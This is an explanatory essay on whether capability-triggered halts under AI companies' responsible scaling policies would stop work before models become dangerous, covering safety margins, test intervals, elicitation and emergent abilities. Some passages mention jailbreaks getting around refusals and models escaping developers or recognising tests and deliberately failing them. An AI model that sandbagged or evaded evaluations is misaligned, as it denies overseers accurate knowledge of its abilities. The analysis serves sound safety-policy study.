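# Whether capability-triggered AI halts would fire in time

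## How a capability-triggered halt works and what "in time" means

A capability-triggered halt stops work on an artificial intelligence (AI) model when tests show that the model has a defined dangerous ability, such as the ability to guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. Since 2023, several leading AI companies have published safety policies that promise such halts, and in 2024 sixteen companies accepted a general version of the promise at a summit in Seoul. Some people who want an immediate stop to AI development think these halts would come too late. Whether they are right depends on what happens inside a company between the moment a model gains the ability and the moment the relevant work stops.

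### Frontier models and the tests for dangerous abilities

The policies concern frontier models, which the companies at Seoul defined as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024, preserved in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents). An earlier definition referred to "today's" most advanced models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that without the word "today's", the frontier moves as models improve.

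A developer produces such a model in a training run, a very large computation that adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that store its knowledge and skills. The developer then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further in cheaper rounds. Engineers then add scaffolding, which is software that lets the model use tools, keep notes, plan and retry. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and retrain the model, so theft of the weights is itself a danger.

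A dangerous-capability test sets a model tasks that indicate whether it could help to cause serious harm. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, September 2024) describes the ideal test for biological weapons. Determined people without expertise would get basic equipment and the model, then try to make and release a weapon, and researchers would see whether they did better than a control group without the model. Ideal tests like this are usually impossible, but researchers can approximate this one with laboratory work on a harmless stand-in, which is slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert play a future AI in a chat with novices, then turn the transcripts into quick automated questions. Most tests in use when Karnofsky wrote were simpler than any of these and consisted of questions to the model about biology or chemistry.

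Such questions are deliberately easier than the real task. A model that does badly on them is unlikely to make a good weapons adviser, but the developer learns little from a good result, because plenty of people can answer biology questions and could never build a weapon. Chris Painter, policy director of the testing organisation METR, calls the reasoning from failed tests an inability argument. In his talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025) said that this argument was becoming harder to make for almost every threat, since models were catching up with even the difficult tasks that testers spent months designing.

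### The commitment, worked through for a biological weapon

An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model has ability X, the developer will delay work until safeguards Y are in place. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper works through a detailed example in which the ability is advising a malicious person interactively, well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his notes, he roughly describes this person as having a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and says "substantial" might mean a chance above 10%.

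The safeguard requires the developer to release the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and to store the weights only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them. Developers already train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users find patterns of dialogue that get around the refusals ("jailbreaks"), and someone who has stolen the weights can train the refusals away. If the developer cannot meet both conditions, it should not release the model, or even store it, until it can. Karnofsky adds that this probably means pausing development at the first warning signs, before the model has fully developed the ability.

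The danger level is the point at which an ability is strong enough to make serious harm possible without further safeguards. The trigger is the test result that sets off the promised response, and a developer can set it below the danger level. The distance between the two is the safety margin, which many policies call a buffer. Published policies also use the terms "tripwire", "threshold" and "critical capability level", sometimes for the danger level and sometimes for the trigger, but questions of timing require distinguishing the two.

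In its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2023) aimed for a sixfold margin in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. A model that only just set off the trigger would still need about six times as much effective compute to reach the level that worried the company.

A halt could instead be triggered by training computation, which is easier to measure than capability, or by the estimated risk of harm, which is what people actually care about. Koessler and colleagues argue that computation is too crude a proxy for risk to do more than identify models that deserve a closer look, and that risk estimates are still too unreliable to govern decisions. Capability is a closer proxy for risk than computation is, and easier to assess than risk itself, so they recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now and use risk estimates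 to help set them. Crossing a threshold need not lead straight to a halt. The *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the industry body the Frontier Model Forum, describes thresholds as marking the point where a model warrants deeper inspection and, in some cases, heightened safeguards.

### Responsible scaling policies and where they came from

A responsible scaling policy is a developer's published set of if-then commitments. OpenAI calls its version a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its version a Frontier Safety Framework. According to Painter, METR, then called ARC Evals, formulated the idea in early 2023 with advisers including the researcher Paul Christiano. Anthropic published its policy on 19 September 2023 and credited METR and Christiano. In its announcement, the company acknowledged that the policy implicitly required it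 to pause training temporarily if the growth of its models outpaced its safety procedures.

A week later, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, from ARC Evals (now METR), set out the general idea. It says a good policy should state which observed abilities would make further scaling unsafe and which protections would contain them. The policy should also explain how the developer will catch early warning signs, whether it is prepared to pause, and how outsiders can check that it keeps its commitments. For extreme cases, such as a model that could automate AI research, the paper recommends an indefinite pause as one possible commitment, because adequate protections might need scientific advances that nobody can schedule.

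A halt under such a policy is a conditional pause, which starts only when tests show a defined ability or level of risk. Under other proposals, a halt would start on a fixed date or immediately. ARC Evals, now METR, edited its text a month after publication, partly because some readers worried that it would seem to call conditional pauses a good substitute for an immediate global pause, if the world could reliably achieve one. In its note explaining the edit, METR took no side on that question and said that views on pauses varied within the organisation.

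OpenAI published a first version of its framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul commitments. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese firm Zhipu.ai, promised to publish thresholds for intolerable risk. In the extreme, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risk below those thresholds. More companies had signed by February 2025. The companies set the thresholds themselves, with input from governments "as appropriate", and the commitments are voluntary.

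Karnofsky had worked with METR on the original idea, and his Carnegie Endowment paper presented it to a wider audience under a name he took from an earlier paper. He called the policies experiments and prototypes, warned that they might not be ready if very dangerous abilities arrived within a few years, and thought voluntary promises alone were unlikely to keep risks low. In May 2025, Anthropic still described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It loosened that commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), on the ground that one company cannot secure the whole industry's safety alone.

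### Training, internal use and release

A "halt" can mean that a developer stops training a model, stops its own staff and systems from using it, or holds back its release to customers. The policies attach different conditions to each. In 2023, Anthropic distinguished between risks that arise from using a model and risks that arise from merely possessing one, since a thief can take weights the company has never released. It therefore required strong security before training a dangerous model, and further protections before anyone used it, inside the company or outside. In OpenAI's first framework, the type of halt depended on how severe the risk remained after safeguards. A "high" risk would prevent deployment, and a "critical" risk would also stop further development.

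Suppose a developer finishes training a model in March, gives its engineers access the same week, runs a full set of tests in April and plans to release the model in June. A worrying result in April leaves two months to stop the release, but by then the engineers have been using the model for a month, and a thief could have copied the weights at any time since March. Halting training in April would be too late to prevent this model from existing, though it could still prevent a more capable successor.

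How much the lost month matters depends on the danger. If the worry is amateurs asking a public product for weapons advice, harm mostly begins with release, so the April result is early enough as long as the weights are secure. If the worry is a model that speeds up AI research, the harmful use happens inside the company and can begin before release, so a test just before release is badly timed. Painter now considers automated AI research a more important turning point than models that can copy themselves across the internet, because a company whose research is automated can hardly put an upper bound on what its next models will be able to do.

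### From the ability to the stop

The sequence starts when the model becomes able to do the dangerous thing, during training or later fine-tuning, and nobody observes that moment. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that a developer could overshoot a level it meant to stop short of, since models come in discrete sizes and testing one in the middle of training takes effort. The company promised a test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during a training run, and one every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. The gap between tests is called the assessment interval. A model that gains a dangerous ability the day after a test can keep growing more capable for the rest of that interval.

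The test then has to reveal the ability. A model may refuse a task it knows how to do, or may lack the fine-tuning or tools it needs to show the skill. Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation, and the elicitation gap is the difference between the ability a test reveals and what the best methods available at the time could reveal. Tests can also overstate ability, for instance when a model has memorised the answers from its training data. METR worried about both errors from the start, and wrote that nobody could be sure of building tests that reliably catch early warnings without constant false alarms.

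If the test does reveal the ability, someone still has to act on the result. Under the 2023 procedure, Anthropic would continue training if the required security was already in place. Otherwise, it would pause training and then determine whether the test had been too cautious. If so, staff would write better tests and update the policy before resuming. If the model was in fact close to the danger level, training would wait for the safeguards. If the model had already passed that level, the company would immediately lock down the weights, and its chief executive and head of security would decide whether to delete them.

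Pausing before the analysis stops work needlessly if the alarm is false, but it keeps the model from becoming more capable while people argue about what the result means. If a company argues first, the full length of the argument adds to the response lag, which is the time from the first evidence of a dangerous ability until the relevant work has stopped. Google DeepMind's first framework, as quoted in the Carnegie Endowment paper, left open whether to pause first. If a model reached the trigger before safeguards were ready, the company would put work on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests.

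A halt can also be partial. If a model already on sale proved more capable than the tests had suggested, Anthropic planned to stop supplying it to new customers and to review existing uses for serious risks. It expected that the safety margin would make full withdrawal unnecessary in most cases.

A model can also become more capable after it is tested, through post-training enhancements, which are improvements such as better fine-tuning or scaffolding that don't require repeating the main training run. The 2023 policy allowed for some of this by counting a model as dangerous if the best techniques then known could bring it to the danger level for less than 1% of its training cost. The definition excluded techniques not yet invented, and the company admitted that their effect was hard to estimate. A developer can retest a model on its own servers and withdraw it, but it can't withdraw a stolen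 copy or weights it has published.

### The timing condition

A halt comes in time if the relevant work has stopped before the model reaches the danger level for that kind of work. For this to hold, the safety margin must be larger than five quantities put together:

- any jump, meaning growth in the ability beyond what the developer expected over the period;
- whatever the test failed to draw out of the model;
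- whatever later enhancements add to the model;
- the expected growth between one test and the next;
- the expected growth from the test until the work stops.

All five have to be in the same unit, whether effective compute or months of progress. They all use up part of the same margin, so a developer with weak tests has less room for slow decisions. In Anthropic's 2023 figures, the fourfold interval between tests takes up most of the sixfold margin and leaves a factor of only 1.5 for everything else. A developer can widen the margin by lowering the trigger, but this causes more halts over models that were never dangerous.

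The sections below begin with the arguments for stopping now and for waiting. They then take these quantities in order: jumps, failures of tests, later enhancements, and the growth that delay allows. After that, they cover the size of the margin and then what companies did when their models reached the thresholds.

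## The case for stopping now and the case for waiting for a trigger

People who want AI development to stop now and people who want it to stop when tests show that a trigger has been reached both support a halt, but at different times. In the forum thread *Will someone write about the symbolic importance of the ask*, a participant who had earlier written up the case for a pause with Joep of the campaign group PauseAI called the decision between tests and a pause "mostly a choice about timing". The two sides disagree about whether the later halt would come too late, and whether waiting would bring any benefit worth the risk.

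### The argument for stopping early

Katja Grace's *AI pause the case for ASAP* (2026) is a reply to people who want a pause at some point, but not yet. Filled out from other writers on her side, the argument runs:

1. Stopping frontier development takes a long time, because it needs public support, workable rules, ways to check compliance and probably an agreement between governments.
2. Models keep improving until the stop is complete.
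3. Nobody can tell exactly how dangerous a new model is, and people will become confident of the danger only late.
4. If the work of stopping begins only then, models may well pass the danger level before it ends.
5. An early stop makes a later one easier, and costs little compared with the harm it might prevent.

Conclusion: governments and companies should start stopping now, before any test shows that they must.

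Much supports the claim that stopping would be slow. Joep's co-writer lists what has to happen after a test signals danger. The leading companies, with perhaps thousands of employees, have to pause, nobody may leak the models, governments have to pass laws and sign agreements, and the public has to go along. A commenter on Grace's post imagines experts working out how to track chips, countries negotiating, the first round failing, and a second round producing an agreement that takes effect two years later. Climate treaties have taken a decade or more to convene, and talks on bilateral nuclear arms treaties have run for three or four years. Someone who expects dangerous models within two or three years will think that negotiations should already have started.

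Another commenter on the same post thought this argument was weak, although they agreed with Grace that a pause should come as soon as possible. They pointed to the controls that the US government had recently put on Fable, an Anthropic model. They thought the government could get about 80% of the way to a pause by telling the big American companies to stop and settling the details afterwards. Someone replied that pausing public release without pausing development was "in many ways worse than useless". The commenter agreed, but thought that with enough political will the government could stop development just as quickly. That seems plausible for companies under one government, but it wouldn't stop companies in other countries. The claim that stopping is slow is therefore much stronger for a worldwide halt than for a domestic one.

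Grace writes that some models already seem dangerous to some degree, that nobody can tell how dangerous the new ones are, and that waiting for confidence means starting very late. Joep's co-writer compares testing to walking towards an abyss in thick mist and planning to halt at the edge. Testers don't know which abilities will prove deadly, and the disaster might happen before they run the test. Somebody answered that each round of testing reduces this uncertainty, since it shows what models can do and how test results relate to harm in the real world. That is true, but it helps only if testers' understanding improves faster than the models do.

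The case for stopping now is stronger if abilities arrive suddenly. Some people expect only a tiny step between an AI that is a good general assistant and one that could run a company. They point out that human brains are not so much larger than chimpanzee brains, yet humans can do far more. If a similarly small change could greatly increase what AI can do, convincing evidence of serious danger might arrive at almost the same time as the danger. The usual objection is that evolution selected for intelligence much more strongly in humans than in chimpanzees, so brain size is a poor guide to how sudden the change was. Evidence from AI models, which the next section examines, is more relevant.

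The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) goes further than Grace. In its 2024 communications strategy, it said that it aimed to convince the major powers to shut down frontier development worldwide, and that nothing less would prevent misaligned systems smarter than humans from destroying humanity. It did not want to spend effort demonstrating frightening abilities, partly because it thinks the ones that worry it most can't be demonstrated until it is too late. If MIRI is right about that, a test for such an ability would be useless as a trigger, and only a test for a weaker, earlier ability could work. MIRI does support other groups' efforts to demonstrate these precursors.

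PauseAI's *FAQ* proposes banning general-purpose AI systems more powerful than today's until people know how to build provably safe ones and have them under democratic control. PauseAI did not think that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, or other models of that time threatened humanity's existence, or that most of the next ones would. It argues for a ban because it is uncertain when a model that does will arrive. Superintelligence might take months or decades, so PauseAI says people should act as if they had very little time. A policy that waits for a defined ability depends on somebody recognizing in advance that the dangerous model is coming.

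### The argument for a trigger

The opposing argument needs more premises, because it has to show both that a later halt would work and that it would be better:

1. Testers who fine-tune a model and give it good tools can find out what it is able to do.
2. Warning signs come before the danger level, either as an easier form of the dangerous ability or as some other ability that improves along with it.
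3. Developers or regulators can therefore set the trigger so low that a model is very unlikely to become dangerous before one sets it off.
4. They will stop when it goes off, and will finish stopping before the margin runs out.
5. A pause that starts later does more good than one that starts now.
6. An early pause would make the later one shorter or less likely.

Conclusion: governments and companies should commit themselves now to stop at the trigger, and keep developing until then.

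Evan Hubinger's *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) is the fullest defence of the premises about testing. Hubinger works at Anthropic and helped draft its policy. He distinguishes whether a model could do something if it tried from whether it would try. He thinks fine-tuning and careful engineering can reliably answer the first question, but nobody yet knows how to answer the second. His plan therefore relies on tests of ability while models are too weak to take over from humans. For stronger models, he wanted policies to leave an explicit gap for developers to fill once they understood models well enough to check their motives.

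Hubinger also thinks it hardly matters which dangerous ability testers measure, because most such abilities should be highly correlated. He would check this and change course if it proved false. But two abilities can rise together from model to model while one crosses its danger level a year before the other. A test for hacking, say, could warn of biological weapons ability only if testers also knew how long one usually takes to follow the other.

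The case for a low trigger is that the chance of pausing too late looks negligible, even to someone who expects fast progress. In 2023, for example, METR had twelve tasks for testing whether a model could act and copy itself without human help. Suppose regulators require a pause once a model passes ten of them. The pause would come too late only if a model that still passed nine or fewer escaped from its developer during training or testing, or recognised the tests and failed them on purpose. Both look much harder than the tasks themselves, and a human in the model's position would probably fail at both.

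This reasoning covers only dangers in which the model acts on its own. A chatbot can help an amateur with a weapon without being able to copy itself, so that danger needs its own trigger. Anyone who makes triggers safe by lowering them must also explain why a properly cautious trigger hasn't already gone off. That is harder to explain now than in 2023, since Painter finds that testers can rule out fewer and fewer capabilities.

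Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, estimated the probability that Anthropic's first trigger would go off before an irreversible catastrophe at "well over 90%". This estimate doesn't cover how long the company would then take to stop. Irreversible catastrophe is also far beyond the danger level, so the estimate could be right even if a model helped somebody kill thousands of people before the trigger went off. Christiano himself saw a small but real risk before the trigger, and said he would have chosen a lower threshold, or stricter protection for every system bigger than LLaMA, a model that Meta had released.

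Commenters pressed Christiano on dangers that nobody has thought of. One wrote that a developer that solves every known problem has in effect trained on the test set, and should not conclude that it is safe. Christiano agreed that unknown dangers were a valid concern, but replied that merely pointing to them would not move governments or companies to take significant action, while a concrete policy at least gives critics something to attack. He may well be right about governments, but his reply is about persuasion and gives no reason to think that a trigger would catch a danger its designers had missed.

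Christiano was more worried about what happens after the warning. He thought that very good policies, well implemented and backed by international regulation, might cut the risk tenfold. A sceptical commenter guessed that even a strong international treaty would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe only from about 60% to about 50%. Christiano replied that it seems extremely difficult to manage risks even once they appear, and that "almost all of the risk comes from our failure to do so". He added that people who want an indefinite pause now should be much more optimistic about this step than the commenter was, since their plan depends on it.

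That is a good point against anyone who calls a triggered halt unworkable but expects to win a worldwide halt this year. To answer it, they would have to show that stopping gets harder with time. Dickens (2026) claims this in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, while granting that an early pause would be hard too. A commenter on Grace's post suggests that campaigning for a pause will be much harder once AI can flood the internet with persuasive articles against it. Christiano expects clear evidence of danger to have the opposite effect, by making governments more willing to act. Nobody in this debate has measured either effect.

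### What the wait would buy

Those who prefer a trigger expect three gains from waiting. Researchers would have stronger models to study during the pause, which much safety work requires. Alarming test results would build political will, which might make the pause longer. Far more people can agree to stop once tests show a system is dangerous than can agree to stop now. Hubinger adds that companies and governments find it easier to give up future profits than present ones. Even people who doubt that current methods will ever produce a dangerous model can support the policy, because if they are right it will never restrict them.

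These arguments favour waiting only if an early pause would make a later one harder. Otherwise the world could pause now, resume, and pause again. Grace says people talk as if there were a stock of "pausing credit" that an early pause would use up. She thinks the first pause is at least as likely to make the second easier, since many people withhold support because they think a pause is impossible, and since nobody should want to try something this important for the first time when it matters most.

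Hubinger's argument for early promises from companies supports Grace here. He rejects the idea that political influence is a finite resource to save up, and says that successes bring more influence. By the same logic, a successful early pause would help the next one. That logic wouldn't apply to an early pause that the public came to see as pointless, which is what Grace's critics fear. One of them was "basically 50-50" on whether an early pause would make a later one more or less likely. Another cited Covid, a single case and so weak evidence either way, and doubted that people who had lived through one round of restrictions would accept the next more readily. The reply was that lockdowns disrupted everybody's life, whereas most people would hardly notice a pause in AI research.

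Christiano also worried that if only the West paused large training runs while chip production continued, progress would speed up afterwards and development would move to laxer countries.

A pause also does harm if it delays something good. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, estimates how much a year of delay must achieve to be worthwhile. About 0.75% of living people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1%. If safe superintelligence would eliminate both, a year's delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on whether one counts the survival of civilisation or the deaths of people now alive. Carlsmith thinks delay could easily meet this threshold for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

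In his calculation, the gain from stronger models matters because the value of a year's pause depends on how much researchers learn during it. If they can learn a great deal from the models they already have, an early year is worth nearly as much as a late one and is safer. If the important problems only show up in stronger models, researchers would spend the first years of an early pause studying the wrong things. Neither Grace nor her critics offer evidence on which is true, and the answer probably differs from problem to problem.

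### Between the two positions

Some people who helped design triggers would have preferred to stop immediately. Christiano wrote in 2023 that in an ideal world the safest course would be to pause at once until people were better prepared. He meant a global, lasting and enforced pause that would also halt production of some computing hardware. He supported triggers because the world was not united behind such a pause and he didn't want it to be the only option. A commenter who had helped draft the testing method for Anthropic's policy held a similar view. They saw perhaps a one in a thousand chance that better scaffolding and fine-tuning could overcome key limitations of the models of the time. They wrote that, given this risk, they would not be scaling up models or publishing their weights if they ran the world.

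These people defended triggers as a compromise and thought stopping was safer than waiting for a trigger. Their support is therefore evidence that triggers are better than carrying on without any, but not that waiting is safer than stopping.

Tests can also complement a pause. In the thread on the symbolic importance of a pause, one participant preferred an immediate pause, or at least a slowdown in which governments cap the computation used for training. They suggested that a very low trigger, such as a model's first clumsy attempts at deception, could slow development further, while good test results could let selected laboratories exceed the cap for safety research.

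Hubinger's main criticism of pause campaigners was that they must have some condition for ending a pause and should write it into a policy. PauseAI does have a condition, which is provable safety under democratic control, and MIRI also wants humanity to build smarter-than-human systems once it knows how to do so safely. Neither has a test that would show when its condition is met. Hubinger's own plan leaves a blank for much the same test, so neither side is much closer to settling how a pause should end.

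The two sides nearly agree on preparation. Carlsmith wants to "build the brakes", meaning to create the option to restrain development if stronger evidence shows that safety requires it. The restraint would work much like a responsible scaling policy, with conditions to meet at each new stage of development. MIRI asks governments and companies to install an "off-switch", meaning controls on computing power and fast procedures that could halt dangerous development if they later decide to. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* proposes more specifically that governments locate all AI chips, require chip designers to add firmware that makes heavy use of a chip depend on a licence, and set up a body to issue the licences. PauseAI doesn't think it is too early to pause, but admits that the mechanism for doing so doesn't exist yet.

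Building the machinery for a fast halt would both answer Grace's argument and weaken it, because the less time a stop takes, the closer to the danger level a trigger can safely be set. Someone who wants to wait for a trigger therefore has even more reason than Grace to want that machinery built early, since their plan fails without it.

A pause may not last forever, even if the mechanism for halting works well. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Research might slow down during a pause, or AI might speed it up. But if the rate held and the leader had stopped at a sixfold margin below the danger level,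 the rogue would need about another 21 months to get from the leader's level to that one. A wide margin therefore gives the leader time to stop and also delays the point at which somebody else reaches the danger level. Stopping earlier adds more time in the same way. Whether the pause starts today or at a trigger, somebody has to keep testing the strongest models while it lasts and tighten the controls as algorithms improve.

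### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about politics, but whether a triggered halt would come in time depends on five questions of fact.

The two sides differ on how abruptly dangerous abilities appear. If these abilities grow gradually, weak forms of them will set off a low trigger, but if a model can go from harmless to dangerous between two tests, there may be no weak form to find. The sides also differ on how well tests measure what a model can do. Hubinger thinks careful testers can find out, while Joep's co-writer doubts that they will know what to look for. It is also uncertain how much a model gains from enhancements after the test. Stopping might take days if it requires an order to one company and years if it requires a treaty.

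The last question is how large a margin developers and governments will accept. Someone who fears the worst on the other four questions will want a trigger that existing models have already passed, so for that person waiting for a trigger is the same policy as stopping now.

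## Whether dangerous abilities appear abruptly

People who doubt that a trigger would fire in time often say that dangerous abilities "jump", a word they use for three different events.

A score can jump because of how testers count successes, even when the underlying skill grows steadily. An ability can jump between two models because the developer trained the later one with far more computation, or by a new method, and built nothing in between. Progress as a whole can also speed up, so that each model improves only modestly on the last but arrives sooner. Better scoring can correct a misleading count, and tests during training can measure an ability at points between the two models, but faster progress still leaves people less time to act on a warning.

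### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. As training computation increases, test scores stay at the level of guessing and then start to rise.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models", a 2022 paper, lists dozens of abilities that appeared abruptly as models grew. OpenAI's GPT-3 models got almost no three-digit sums right across several orders of magnitude of training computation, then began to succeed at about 2 × 10²² elementary calculations. LaMDA, a Google model family, began to succeed at about 10²³. On MMLU, an exam of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² calculations did no better than guessing,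 while models trained with 30 to 50 times as many did far better.

One of their cases shows that experts can misread a lack of improvement with scale. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when shown a single example. Its developers suspected the model's architecture or training objective, and suggested building a different kind of model of about the same size. Google later trained PaLM without changing either, using about eight times as much computation as GPT-3, and it beat chance. Before PaLM, a safety team could have cited GPT-3's developers for the view that this kind of model was unsuited to the task.

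Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these turns came from how the tests were scored. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose the chance of getting each token right rises smoothly as models grow. Many tests give a point only if the entire answer is right, so the score on a five-token answer is roughly the chance for one token raised to the fifth power. That score stays close to zero while the model is weak, then climbs steeply.

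"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used GPT-3's arithmetic to test whether abrupt gains in ability result from how answers are scored. When the researchers counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the sudden improvement became gradual. When they kept all-or-nothing scoring but asked many more questions, they found that small models which had seemed to score zero were right slightly more often than chance. A test of a hundred questions will usually miss a success rate of one in a thousand. They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two of the 39 scoring rules, both of which give no credit for a nearly right answer. By using a sufficiently harsh rule, they could also produce "emergent" abilities in image models, where nobody had reported any.

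Large gaps in size between models can also make an ability seem to appear more abruptly than it did. The GPT-3 family that Schaeffer and colleagues could query had only four sizes, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next. With so few models, nobody can tell whether an ability arrived suddenly or grew steadily across the gap.

Schaeffer and colleagues said that language models might still have emergent abilities. Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six tasks, larger models gave correct answers a higher probability even at sizes where scores still looked random. But they could not tell from this at what size the scores would start to rise, which someone setting a trigger needs to know.

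### Thirty steps in a row

The arithmetic of long answers also applies to long attacks. Suppose an attack on a computer network takes 30 steps, all of which must succeed, and the model's chance of success is the same at every step and doesn't depend on the other steps. If that chance is 0.90, the whole attack succeeds with probability 0.90³⁰, or about 4%. At 0.95 the probability is about 21%, and at 0.99 it is about 74%.

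| Success at each step | Success of the whole attack | Chance that ten attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.1% | 99% |
| 0.90 | 4% | 65% |
| 0.95 | 21% | 9% |
| 0.99 | 74% | below 0.001% |

An attacker has to complete every step. Someone who gets through 27 of 30 steps and then fails hasn't stolen anything, so the all-or-nothing score tracks the harm. The jump from 4% to 74% is therefore more than an artefact of scoring, even though the underlying skill rose only from 0.90 to 0.99. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that in many settings that matter for policy, the quantity people care about may itself be discontinuous.

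The argument about scoring therefore shows only that an underlying ability may grow smoothly, not that the danger does, and this helps only those who measure that ability. If a team gives the 0.90 model ten attempts at the whole attack, all ten will fail about two times in three, and the team may report that the model can't do it. Scoring each step would show that the model succeeds at nine steps in ten.

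The size of the first team's surprise depends on the gap in ability between one model and the next. Suppose each new model halves the failure rate at each step of the attack, from 20% to 10%, 5%, 2.5% and 1.25%. The success rate for the whole attack then rises from 0.1% to 4%, 21%, 47% and 69%. That is fast, but no single model takes the attack from hopeless to likely. If a developer skips two models and goes straight from a 20% failure rate to 2.5%, the success rate jumps from 0.1% to 47%. All-or-nothing scoring produces a surprise that large only when the gap between models is also large, and tests partway through training would reveal some of the rise.

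Attackers can also try more than once if failed attempts use few resources and alert nobody. With a 4% success rate, the chance of at least one success is 35% in ten attempts and 88% in fifty. The danger level may therefore lie at the bottom of the steep part of the curve, where the results of a short test still look reassuring.

This assumes that the steps are equally hard and independent, and Schaeffer and colleagues admit that independence is false even for tokens. Suppose a model can do 29 of the steps reliably but cannot do the last one. Its average score is 97%, and every attack fails. If the next model learns the missing step, nearly every attack succeeds. Testers who look only at the average step score would get no warning. They would have to find the hardest step and test it separately, which requires knowing how the attack works. They would also have to consider whether a human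 accomplice could supply that step, in which case the earlier model was already dangerous.

### Predicting when an ability will appear

If testers can't follow every step, they might still predict when flat test scores will start to rise. One possible warning sign is training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of its training text. This loss falls smoothly and predictably as developers use more computation.

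*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) trained more than 30 models on the same collection of text and tested them on 12 sets of tasks in English and Chinese. The largest model was about a hundred times the size of the smallest, but models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size. On eight of the sets, scores improved from the beginning. On the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematical word problems, no model did better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, after which scores climbed gradually.

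They then rescored the exam questions by the probability the model assigned to the right answer, and the turn was still there. Snell and colleagues found the same on MMLU and a set of commonsense questions. So all-or-nothing scoring explains many, but not all, of the reported jumps.

Du and colleagues found that test scores stay at the level of guessing until a model's loss falls to a certain threshold, after which the ability grows gradually. A trigger set just above the level of guessing could therefore still go off well before the danger level. These results count against forecasting an ability from earlier scores, but much less against using a low trigger with frequent tests. Loss itself could serve as the warning if researchers knew the threshold in advance. But Du and colleagues found it by training models past it, and their figure of 2.2 is specific to one collection of text and one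 model design.

Snell and colleagues tried to locate the bend before any model had reached it. They noticed that a model which fails a task when given a few examples in its prompt may succeed after fine-tuning on that task. Fine-tuning moves the bend towards weaker models, and more fine-tuning data moves it further. They took saved versions of a model with three billion parameters, all close to guessing on the task, and fine-tuned them on different amounts of data. They then fitted a curve to the results:

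E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

Here D is the number of fine-tuning examples, E is the loss at which scores begin to rise, and k, α and C are constants the researchers estimate from the data. Reducing D to the few examples in an ordinary prompt gives a prediction for models without fine-tuning. The researchers checked these predictions against models of seven and thirteen billion parameters from the same family.

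The predictions were accurate but didn't reach far ahead. On MMLU and a set of mathematical word problems, the method worked with models trained on about a quarter of the computation needed for the ability to appear (4.3 and 3.9 times less). On commonsense questions and a test of grammatical judgement, it required models trained on about half the computation needed (1.9 and 2.3 times less). The longest-range predictions would therefore reach about one of Anthropic's fourfold assessment intervals ahead, and the others about half an interval. OpenAI had predicted some scores from models trained with a thousand times less computation, but on tasks where the small models already did better than chance. Prediction is much harder before scores rise above chance, which is when a warning would be most useful.

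The method also needs a set of examples of the task, so it can't warn of an ability that nobody has thought to look for. Snell and colleagues caution that fine-tuning on one task may reveal less when a model has to combine many skills to act on its own, as it would in a cyberattack. Their most ambitious prediction was that Meta's LLaMA 2 would begin to solve a set of hard programming problems at about 325 billion parameters. They couldn't check it because the largest LLaMA 2 model had 70 billion.

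*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that individual abilities appear abruptly and at random while training loss falls smoothly. By altering a few attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words a model draws on, the researchers could make an ability appear earlier than it otherwise would have. They connect their findings to an earlier hypothesis that a model learns a very large number of small skills, each suddenly, and that the average over all of them looks smooth.

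This is nearly the reverse of what Schaeffer and colleagues described. They found that a score could jump while the underlying improvement was smooth, whereas here many small jumps combine into a smooth average. If both happen, steady overall progress is little help in predicting when a particular ability will appear. This also weakens Hubinger's hope that testing for one dangerous ability could stand in for testing for others, since abilities might appear in a different order from one training run to the next.

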